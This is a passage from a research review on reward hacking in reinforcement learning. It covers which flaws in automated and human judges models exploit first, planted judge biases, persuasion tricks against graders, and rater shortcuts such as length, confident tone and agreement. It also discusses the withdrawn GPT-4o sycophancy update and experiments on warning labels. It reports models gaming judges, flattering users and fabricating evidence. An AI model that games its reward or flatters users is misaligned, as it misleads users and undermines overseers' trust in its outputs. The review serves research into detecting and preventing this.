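When the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer's advantage is about 2.5. When it accepts seven, each accepted answer's advantage is about 0.35. Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted around 20% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted worthless answer therefore counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems, even though the judges accepted 14.7% of worthless answers on both sets.

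Rejections matter too, because a rejected answer gets a negative advantage. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, a pattern's advantage is

(f − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7)

so a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the group's answers in general. The invented patterns show how much this changes.

| Invented pattern | Average advantage, hard problems (q = 20%) | Average advantage, easy problems (q = 65%) |
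|---|---|---|
| A, accepted 20% of the time | 0 | −0.88 |
| B, accepted 90% of the time | 1.64 | 0.49 |

Pattern A earns two rewards per step but does not spread, because an ordinary attempt at a hard problem does just as well. On easy problems, training removes it. Exposure does not account for how a pattern compares with ordinary attempts. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied the average advantage by how often the model wrote the pattern, the result separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did (0.993 against 0.974).

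The same reasoning may explain why wrong programs did not become a larger share of rewarded outputs in Zhang's experiment. Correct programs also passed the short test suites, so wrong ones had no advantage.

The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, which weakens the comparison, and Lyu and colleagues did not repeat the training within a single source. However, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a similar effect in coding, where models trained on easier problems began to cheat about 70 steps later on average. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested also cheated more at harder versions of puzzle games. That study involved no training, so the GRPO formula cannot be the only reason difficulty encourages cheating.

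Easy problems may offer only temporary protection if hard ones follow. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) analysed 325 coding runs and found that putting easy problems first made cheating dominant earlier than many other orders did. They suggest that the hard problems then bunch together late in training, where few correct answers compete with the cheats. They also found that cheating does not always become dominant sooner in a model that cheats more at the outset, because the order of problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all matter. Exposure is therefore a better guide to the order of the patterns within one run than to which of two differently designed runs will go wrong first.

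### Later takeovers

The first pattern to take hold does not always last. In three of the four runs with pairs 1 and 2, the rival pattern also took hold, 10, 20 and 130 steps later, and had displaced the first by the end of training. The rivals' exposures had been between 0.89 and 1.46, too low for any pattern to take hold first in the main runs.

In pair 1, the judge initially accepts about 21% of all outputs. It accepts 90% of outputs that claim a proof exists and 61% of those that claim expertise. Each claim that a proof exists therefore has a larger average advantage, but the model makes that claim far less often, so it is rewarded more often for claiming expertise and starts doing so more. Once claims of expertise fill most groups, the group average rises to about 61%, and another such claim is no better than average. A claim that a proof exists still scores well above average, so these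 claims keep becoming more common as long as the model occasionally makes one.

In the remaining run, the model had stopped writing the pattern that the judge accepted more often by then, so it kept exploiting the first one. Across all the experiments, the model exploited a second pattern in six runs, and each time the second had a higher false acceptance rate than the first. Testing the judge alone may therefore be more useful for predicting which pattern a long run will end with than which one the model will exploit first.

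### Blocking a pattern

Lyu and colleagues imitated a developer patching a flaw after discovering it. They repeated four runs on hard problems with an added rule that rejected one pattern regardless of the judge's verdict.

| Pattern blocked | What the model exploited first |
|---|---|
| The most accepted one (two runs) | The same pattern as before |
| The one exploited first (one run) | The pattern with the next-highest exposure |
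| The one exploited first (another run) | The pattern ranked third by exposure among those left |

Blocking the pattern that the judge accepted most often did not change which flaw was exploited first, even though a test of the judge would have flagged that pattern as the worst flaw. Blocking the flaw that was exploited first shifted exploitation to another flaw and delayed it by only 10 or 20 steps.

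Exposure predicted three of the four results in advance, while the false acceptance rate alone predicted none. In the run where exposure failed, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the starting model's outputs in general 26% of the time, so the pattern had almost no advantage. The score that corrects for this also failed in a close contest, ranking a pattern with an exposure of 2.15 above the actual winner, which had 2.04.

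Patching also has limits when the aim is a better judge overall. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes six rounds of rewriting a judge's grading instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to reference ratings. The gains levelled off, and the only reliable improvement came from fixing the order in which the judge wrote its output. The evidence is one engineer's field report on 54 code repositories, and another model produced most of the reference ratings.

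If a judge has no large flaw on the list, nobody has to choose what to patch. One of Lyu and colleagues' judges, which gives a verdict without written reasoning, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model exploited it. Huang and colleagues trained a model against a larger judge of the same family, and the rewards that judge gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

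### Biases planted in the judge

Lyu and colleagues planted habits in the model and left the judges unchanged. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, altered the judging instead. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on instruction following and health questions, with a judge that scored each answer against written criteria. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had one chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, a fixed format or self-praise. Because they knew the score without the bonus, they could see when the model began to add the feature at the expense of quality.

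It did so in six of eight settings. Wang and colleagues compared the timing with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature appeared more often in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
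| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

Models were quicker to exploit features that tended to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answer that contains it. Lyu and colleagues' patterns cannot be reinforced this way because they replace the answer altogether. There were only six cases, and the two slowest both involved self-praise, so the odds ratio may just reflect which features a model produces most readily.

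Exposure may explain the two settings where the model did not learn to exploit the bias. Wang and colleagues think the model rarely produced the rewarded feature there, so the judge had few chances to reward it, however large the bonus. But each run contained only one planted bias, so the experiment shows how long a model takes to find a given flaw, not which of several it would exploit first.

Once exploitation began, the difficulty of producing a feature affected how fast it spread. When simply asked, the model produced the required format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. The format spread much more slowly than the other features, and changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast it spread.

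### Persuasive wording

Other studies add persuasive wording to wrong answers and measure how a judge's verdict changes. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested seven techniques on 14 model judges that graded faulty mathematics solutions from 0 to 5. In the four judges it covers in most detail, the most effective technique was to tell the judge that it had approved similar reasoning before. When this worked, it raised scores by 3.55% on average, compared with 0.89% for appeals to pity.

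Such a ranking may not carry over from one judge to another. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 41 techniques on 14 judges that checked answers about images. The judges differed widely in which techniques worked best on them, with agreement of about 0.15 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Deliberate persuasion worked no better than ordinary explanation: persuasive arguments made judges reject 12.5 percentage points fewer wrong answers, and plain explanations 12.7 points fewer. The judges became more lenient towards both right and wrong answers, with no clear change in how well they told them apart.

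Neither team trained a sender, so their results give only one of the two factors in exposure. A model solving equations has little reason to remind the grader of its past decisions, so that technique would probably start with almost no exposure even though it ranked first. Plain explanations, by contrast, appear in nearly every answer, but under GRPO a feature shared by the whole group gives no answer an advantage over the others. Training would act on the differences between explanations, which these tests did not measure.

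### Patterns nobody planted

Lyu and colleagues tested one small model on one kind of mathematics, with 14 patterns they already knew about. A larger model might find a pattern that nobody has listed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that also learned to exploit a weak judge's errors on medical questions, with the same trend at 14 and 32 billion parameters. But it includes no prediction of which errors the models would exploit first.

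The more serious limitation is that the habits were planted. The experiment shows that a model with a given habit will exploit the matching flaw, but not how such habits arise in ordinary training data. Contaminated data is one plausible route. Lyu and colleagues cite a result from *Countdown-Code*, where cheating returned during reinforcement learning even though only about 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained cheating.

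The habits are also harder to measure when they haven't been planted. Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 samples to find every pattern that could win, because the winners were fairly common by then. In the original model, all 14 patterns together appeared about once in 9,000 answers. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, has tried to estimate such rare events by steering a model towards known exploits and correcting for the steering. Early in training, its estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. The estimates could still rank the patterns correctly if the error were similar for each one.

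## The shortcuts of human raters

Lyu and colleagues measured both a model's habits and an automated judge's errors, so they could predict which of the judge's flaws the model would exploit first. Nobody seems to have made both measurements for human raters. Researchers have instead studied particular shortcuts, and the best documented are length, layout, confident tone and agreement. When raters reward one of these features, the reward model can learn to reward it too, which leads the trained model to produce more of it.

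A rater who prefers the longer of two correct answers has not made a mistake. That preference leads to false acceptance only if it also makes raters more likely to judge a wrong answer to be correct. Most preference data cannot show whether this happens, because raters choose between two answers without saying whether either is correct.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked length through all three steps. They trained reward models on three preference datasets, then used PPO to train seven-billion-parameter Llama models against those reward models.

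| Dataset | Source of preferences | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens, before → after training | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | Upvotes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

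The annotators' preference for length was the weakest of the three, yet it led to the strongest correlation and the largest increase in length. Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason in how the reward models learned. Most pairs of answers were hard to rank, and the models stayed unsure about them. Their few confident rankings mostly followed length, including the wrong ones. The WebGPT reward model had apparently learned little besides length, since its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6% when the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers no longer had an advantage.

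Developers have since corrected for length, in some cases too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether one older reward model and four recent ones scored correct answers to school mathematics problems above wrong ones. They ran the test first with correct answers of about 171 words, then with the same answers padded to about 477. The older model did better with the padded answers. Several of the newer ones did worse, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

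Fein and colleagues did not train language models against these reward models, so it is unclear whether models trained today become as wordy as those of 2023.

### Layout

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used list-style formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. Formatted answers may also be better in other ways, so the researchers had a language model rewrite the same answers with and without lists. Models preferred the list version in 89.5% of cases, and the reward models' rate was about the same as people's.

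Layout is unusual in this respect. The researchers exaggerated length, layout, jargon, flattery and vagueness one at a time. On average, the exaggeration had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive one with a reward model's (0.36). Human taste can explain why a reward model scores lists highly, but it explains much less about why one scores vague answers highly.

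For the effect on trained models, Bharadwaj and colleagues rely on a study by Xuanchang Zhang and colleagues, which found that alignment training easily amplifies preferences for lists and emojis. They did not test whether a list makes a wrong answer easier to accept, so their results show only a style preference.

### Confident tone

The evidence on tone comes closer to measuring false acceptance. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked models to write in a cautious or an assertive style. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, then marked outputs that contained factual errors. The researchers, acting as experts, checked a sample themselves. The last column is calculated from the other two and makes the generous assumption that every output the crowdworkers marked was wrong.

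| Requested tone | Marked wrong by crowdworkers | Marked wrong by experts | Wrong outputs missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| None requested | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The assertive outputs contained the most errors, yet crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in them. The percentages in the last column are rough because the expert figures come from only about 60 outputs per tone. The study also does not report how often crowdworkers marked correct outputs as wrong, so the percentages cannot show whether a confident tone makes raters less discerning or just more lenient.

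A separate group of crowdworkers tended to give more assertive answers higher scores for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68). Better answers may sound more assured, so this does not prove that tone raised the scores.

Reward models, like human raters, score confident answers higher. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers that were otherwise identical. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge was added to the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

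The third step has the weakest support. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. But the models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

### Agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, then estimated how well each feature predicted the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, although raters also favoured truthful answers.

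But agreement is often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the cases by whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
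|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters rewarded agreement mostly when it was deserved. Visitors to Chatbot Arena also rewarded it when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries had almost no overall preference for agreement. Sharma and colleagues' finding can still be correct, since a weak preference may predict choices better than 22 weaker ones. But how much raters reward agreement depends on who they are and what task they are given.

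Sharma and colleagues also tested more directly whether people accept falsehoods. They presented 266 common misconceptions as users' opinions and showed crowdworkers two replies, one agreeing persuasively and one explaining the mistake. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Flattery cannot explain their errors, because they had not stated the misconception themselves. Much like Wen and colleagues' readers, they were choosing between two plausible arguments without fact-checking tools.

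The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 made the same kind of error. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred a reply that agreed with the user over a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it preferred agreement over a correction without an explanation 95% of the time.

Newer reward models still have this weakness. Fein and colleagues picked questions each model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion to them. The table shows two of the five models, with d′ and c calculated from the rates of agreement.

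| Reward model | Agrees with a correct user | Agrees with a mistaken user | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 95.9% | 23.7% | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58.3% | 2.4 | −1.4 |

The second model accepts more than twice as many wrong suggestions but distinguishes right suggestions from wrong ones about as well as the first, so the two differ mostly in leniency. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases on length and hedging by removing a single direction from a model's activations. The same method could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

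Training has had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning for Claude 2, two forms of it increased: praising work that the user liked and repeating the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same preference model just to pick the best of up to 32 answers, repeated mistakes became less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) says the earlier evidence is mostly observational and does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

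Human taste may not be the main source of sycophancy. When people compared Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten answers, they chose the flattering version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the choices of an AI judge following Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The fitted model gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the principles explicitly discourage it.

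### Unstable ratings

Raters may also have less settled opinions than the training method assumes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted a psychology experiment on "choice blindness", in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers. On four trials per person, Wu presented the rejected answer as their choice on the next page and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91% of the switches.

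The switch happened after the rating, when participants could no longer see the two answers side by side, so the result may reflect poor memory for unfamiliar text. It does not mean that 91% of ratings are arbitrary. Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, which is a more direct sign of instability.

Wu then trained reward models on data with a growing share of the labels reversed at random. With 10% reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, too little for most developers to notice. With half reversed, the labels contained no information, but the correlation between reward and length had risen from 0.16 to 0.39. The reward model cannot have learned this preference for length from raters, because random labels favour neither long answers nor short ones. Some of what looks like a human shortcut may therefore come from how reward models learn when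 the ratings contain little information.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of a shortcut reaching the public. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

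In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

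Unlike a hired annotator's rating, a thumbs-up comes from the user, whose own opinion or plan the model has just praised or criticised. When the model agrees with the user, it is therefore also agreeing with its rater.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which found no serious problem, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

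The user trial could hardly have revealed the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the update had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the trial. Zhou's self-judging model likewise won more approval without becoming more accurate.

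OpenAI published no measurements, and it presented this explanation as an early assessment. Outsiders cannot tell from its account how much the thumbs signal contributed compared with the other changes, or how many false statements users accepted.

Memory, another suspected cause, has some independent support. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question. Unwarranted agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, but a profile of somebody else had little effect. A model can therefore adapt its agreement to a particular person without further training.

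### Which shortcut comes first

If Lyu and colleagues' finding about exposure carries over to human raters, training should first increase the features that a model already produces often and that raters often reward. In ordinary conversation, these include length, layout, confidence and agreement. Fabricated evidence, or code that works only on likely tests, should emerge only with longer training or harder tasks. This order is an inference from experiments with automated judges and deliberately planted habits, and no experiment has tested it with human raters.

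A theoretical result gives it some support. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the argument of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the direction in which agreement changes depends on how agreement and reward vary together in the starting model's answers. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, a small amount of training changes its share by about

p(1 − p) × g / λ

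where p is the feature's starting share, g is how much more reward answers with the feature earn on average, and λ is the weight of the penalty for straying from the starting model. The change is small when the feature is rare, and also when nearly every answer already has it.

The invented figures below show what this implies. For simplicity, each row treats the feature as the only thing that affects reward.

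| Invented feature | Starting share | Extra reward | Light training (λ = 2) | Heavy training (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List layout | 30% | 0.4 | 34% | 76% |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | 10% | 0.5 | 12% | 58% |
| Confident tone | 95% | 1.0 | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| Fabricated quotation | 1% | 2.0 | 3% | Nearly 100% |

Light training increases list layout the most, which is the most common feature that isn't already near its maximum. Fabricated quotations earn the most reward but increase the least at first. After heavy training, they appear in almost every response. Lyu and colleagues similarly saw patterns that their judges accepted more often become dominant at a late stage.

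The human data loosely fit the first part of this order. Answers on WebGPT more than doubled in length, although annotators only slightly preferred longer ones, and GPT-4o became noticeably more agreeable after a single update. Neither case shows what came first, because Singhal and colleagues compared models only before and after training, and OpenAI released no record of how the behaviour developed.

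Other results are evidence against a fixed order. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose criteria stressed values, such as supportiveness, chosen because they were likely to favour sycophancy. They compared it with models trained on the opposite criteria. The difference in unwarranted agreement was 0.3 points after 10 steps, 1.7 after 500 and only 3 after 1,000, even though this behaviour was common from the start. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, worthless patterns took hold within 300 steps. The setups differ too much for a direct comparison, but a common and rewarded habit evidently doesn't always spread quickly.

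Fabrication is not always rare before reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues' model and Wei and colleagues' prosecutors already invented some evidence at that stage, so on tasks like these, fabrication could be among the first things training reinforces. Training may not reinforce length first if the reward model penalises it. The order therefore depends on the task, the starting model and the reward model, and a list of human weaknesses is not enough to predict it.

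Testing the order would require making both of Lyu and colleagues' measurements with human judges. Fresh raters would need to judge whether answers from several points in training are correct, because preferences alone could show that lists had become more common but not that people had begun to accept more errors.

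## What happens when judges are warned

If people accept wrong answers because they rely on shortcuts such as length or a confident tone, a simple remedy is to warn them beforehand that an answer may be misleading. ChatGPT's standard notice that it "can make mistakes" is a forewarning of this kind. But a warning can lower the false acceptance rate just by making judges more skeptical of every answer, so its effect on accurate answers matters too.

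### Suspicion and human lies

McCornack and Levine (1990), in *When lovers become leery*, studied suspicion in 107 unmarried couples. They blamed poor methods for earlier studies' failure to link suspicion with accuracy. They predicted that moderate suspicion would make people much better at detecting a partner's lies, and found that it did, but only under certain conditions. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, notes that warning people of possible deception had reduced their truth bias without removing it.

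Levine later reinterpreted these results. In 2011, he and Rachel Kim induced three levels of suspicion in 91 people, who then judged videotaped denials of cheating. If moderate suspicion were best, accuracy should have peaked at the middle level. The results better fitted the view that suspicion makes people better at recognising lies but worse at recognising truths, leaving their overall accuracy about the same.

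A worked example shows why. *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges, who on average recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies, and so believed 53% of lies. Suppose a warning raises these judges' threshold for belief by 0.15 standard deviations without changing their ability to tell lies from truths.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
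|---|---|---|
| Truths believed | 61% | 55% |
| Lies believed (false acceptance) | 53% | 47% |
| All messages believed, if half are lies | 57% | 51% |
| Accuracy, if half are lies | 54% | 54% |
| Accuracy, if one in ten is a lie | 60% | 55% |
| Accuracy, if nine in ten are lies | 48% | 53% |

The warned judges catch six more lies in every hundred, but they also doubt six more truths in every hundred. They still believe slightly more than half of what they hear, so their truth bias is smaller but not gone. Whether the warning helps depends on how common lies are.

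The gains and losses do not always cancel. A very trusting judge who believes 95% of truths and 85% of lies is right 55% of the time when half the messages are lies. Raising that judge's threshold for belief to the midpoint between truths and lies would increase accuracy to 62%, even if the judge became no better at telling them apart. Romantic partners tend to trust each other, which may be why suspicion improved accuracy in the 1990 experiment.

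Other studies disagree about whether suspicion affects accuracy. Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, list three that found little or no effect and six that found effects in varying directions. They point out that studies could miss opposite effects on truths and lies if they do not separate the two. In their first experiment, 93 students watched eight videos while either squinting, which was meant to induce distrust, or opening their eyes wide. Distrust mainly hurt the students' recognition of truths.

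Stel and colleagues partly blame false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine doubts this, because the signs people wrongly look for, such as averted eyes, are mostly useless rather than reliably misleading. He adds that results from a handful of speakers depend heavily on which speakers the researchers chose.

At least one experiment suggests that a warning can help people tell lies from truths. In *Unconscious deception detection measured by finger skin temperature and indirect veracity judgments*, participants believed 73.3% of truths and 67.5% of lies before a warning, and 78.1% of truths and 63.2% of lies after it. These rates give a d′ of 0.17 before the warning and 0.44 after. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the warned phase presumably came second, as people cannot forget a warning.

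All these experiments probably understate the difference between a warned judge and an ordinary listener, because asking someone to rate honesty already raises the possibility of a lie. Levine's favourite example of unprompted belief is that participants almost never suspect a research assistant who poses as another participant. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were similarly on alert, since their job was to spot wrong answers, but they still accepted more of them after the model was trained with RLHF.

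### Banners above a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about chatbots in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each of the 2,610 participants talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict in their own life, such as one over excluding somebody.

This chatbot was GPT-4o, and the researchers made it flatter users through instructions rather than training. They told it to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and not to suggest any action, such as an apology, unless the user asked about it.

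One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation:

- **Basic:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Sycophancy:** a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- **Impact:** the sycophancy warning, plus a statement that such agreement harms people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how right they thought they had been, and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change their own behaviour. The table shows the difference between each group and the group without a label in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

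| Outcome | Basic | Sycophancy | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in having been right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
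| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The basic banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The two explicit warnings made people slightly less trusting of the chatbot and less likely to see it as objective. Neither warning measurably changed people's belief that they were right or their willingness to make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence on them. The evidence is weaker for the claim about influence. They decided in advance to treat any benefit below 0.15 standard deviations as too small to matter, but for both explicit warnings, the confidence interval for people's belief that they had been right includes benefits larger than that. The estimated changes in this belief (−0.08 and −0.09) are also close to the change in perceived objectivity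 (−0.11), although only the change in objectivity is statistically significant. The data are therefore also consistent with a small effect on both perceived objectivity and people's belief that they had been right.

The experiment also had no group that used a neutral chatbot, so it does not show how much influence a warning could have removed. Earlier studies cited by Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattering chatbots made people less willing to repair a conflict. Nobody can determine who was right in these private disputes, so the experiment gives no false acceptance rate.

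One possible explanation for the weak effect is that the warnings left people feeling just as understood and cared for by the chatbot. Another is that people accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them.

### Warnings about political persuasion

Warnings had much larger effects in two experiments where a chatbot tried to change people's political views. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested 3,208 Americans in total. The chatbot argued against each person's initial opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle of the scale. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95%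 confidence interval 37% to 60%).

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave 1,500 British adults a chatbot with the most persuasive prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues' study. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim. Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with both.

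The label probably failed because it added nothing to what people already knew. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% of participants said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Participants who had read the instructions reported arguing back more in their minds and found the conversation more manipulative.

The contrast with the flattering chatbot may arise because people who learn that a chatbot wants to change their minds can resist by keeping their opinions, while people who learn that a chatbot flatters have to question opinions they would like to keep. No experiment has compared the two kinds of influence directly, and the studies measured different outcomes.

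Neither political experiment shows that warned people became better at judging what the chatbot told them. Persuasive chatbots mix accurate claims with inaccurate ones, and people who resist both equally have become more skeptical without getting better at telling them apart. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's general trust in AI, which suggests that the warning did not make them suspicious of everything. But the researchers did not test whether people still accepted accurate claims, which they leave as a question for later research.

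### Warnings that point to the error

A more specific warning can name the sender's aim or point to the part of a message that may be wrong. Naming the aim added little in Orchinik and Rand's second study. The general warning reduced the change in people's views by 3.2 points, and one that also revealed which side the chatbot would argue reduced it by 3.5 points.

Pointing to likely errors looks more promising than giving general warnings. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people handle wrong answers from AI systems and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial they describe, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's trust in AI but did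 not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

A third study in the review, with 400 participants, tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each made people rely less on wrong advice in at least some settings, but people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad. By contrast, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find errors in three kinds of task.

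*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu, Chang and Kuik, 2025) compared general and specific warnings. Participants answered multiple-choice questions on American history with help from an AI system whose answers were sometimes wrong. One group saw no warning, one saw the standard notice to "check important info", and one saw a warning about the specific problem in the answer. The table shows the share of questions participants got right.

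| AI answer | No warning | Standard warning | Tailored warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Subtle error or biased wording | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Clear factual error | 56% | 69% | 81% |

This pilot had only 18 participants. The percentages fit six people per group answering six questions of each type, or 36 answers per cell. If so, the bottom row shows 20, 25 and 29 correct answers, and the group given the tailored warning got four more right than the group given the standard one. The margin of error on that difference would be about 20 percentage points in either direction, even if every answer were independent.

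Zhu and colleagues report a statistically significant difference among the three groups (p = 0.006), but this does not show that a tailored warning works better than a standard one. The gap between the tailored warning and no warning is larger, at nine answers, but a couple of unusually careful people in a group of six could account for much of it. People also did worse on the errors that were supposed to be easier to spot, perhaps because those questions were harder. The pilot gives a reason to run a larger experiment, but its percentages are not reliable estimates.

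Tailored warnings also have a practical problem, because someone or something has to find the error before writing the warning. One participant noticed that a system that knows what is wrong with an answer could simply give the right one. Finding the error is hardest in the cases that matter most here, such as a flawed program that passes every test a judge thinks of. Describing a model's habits requires less knowledge. Developers could warn readers that a model tends to take quotations out of context without knowing which of its quotations are misleading.

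Evidence of a particular adviser's past mistakes can also protect people. In some experiments, Jones and colleagues showed people the correct answer after each conversation, though they did not test warnings. An adviser that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time without this feedback and 21% with it. Without feedback, an adviser that was always right persuaded them only 38% of the time, so people could not tell the two apart from the conversations alone.

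### Writers who expect a detector

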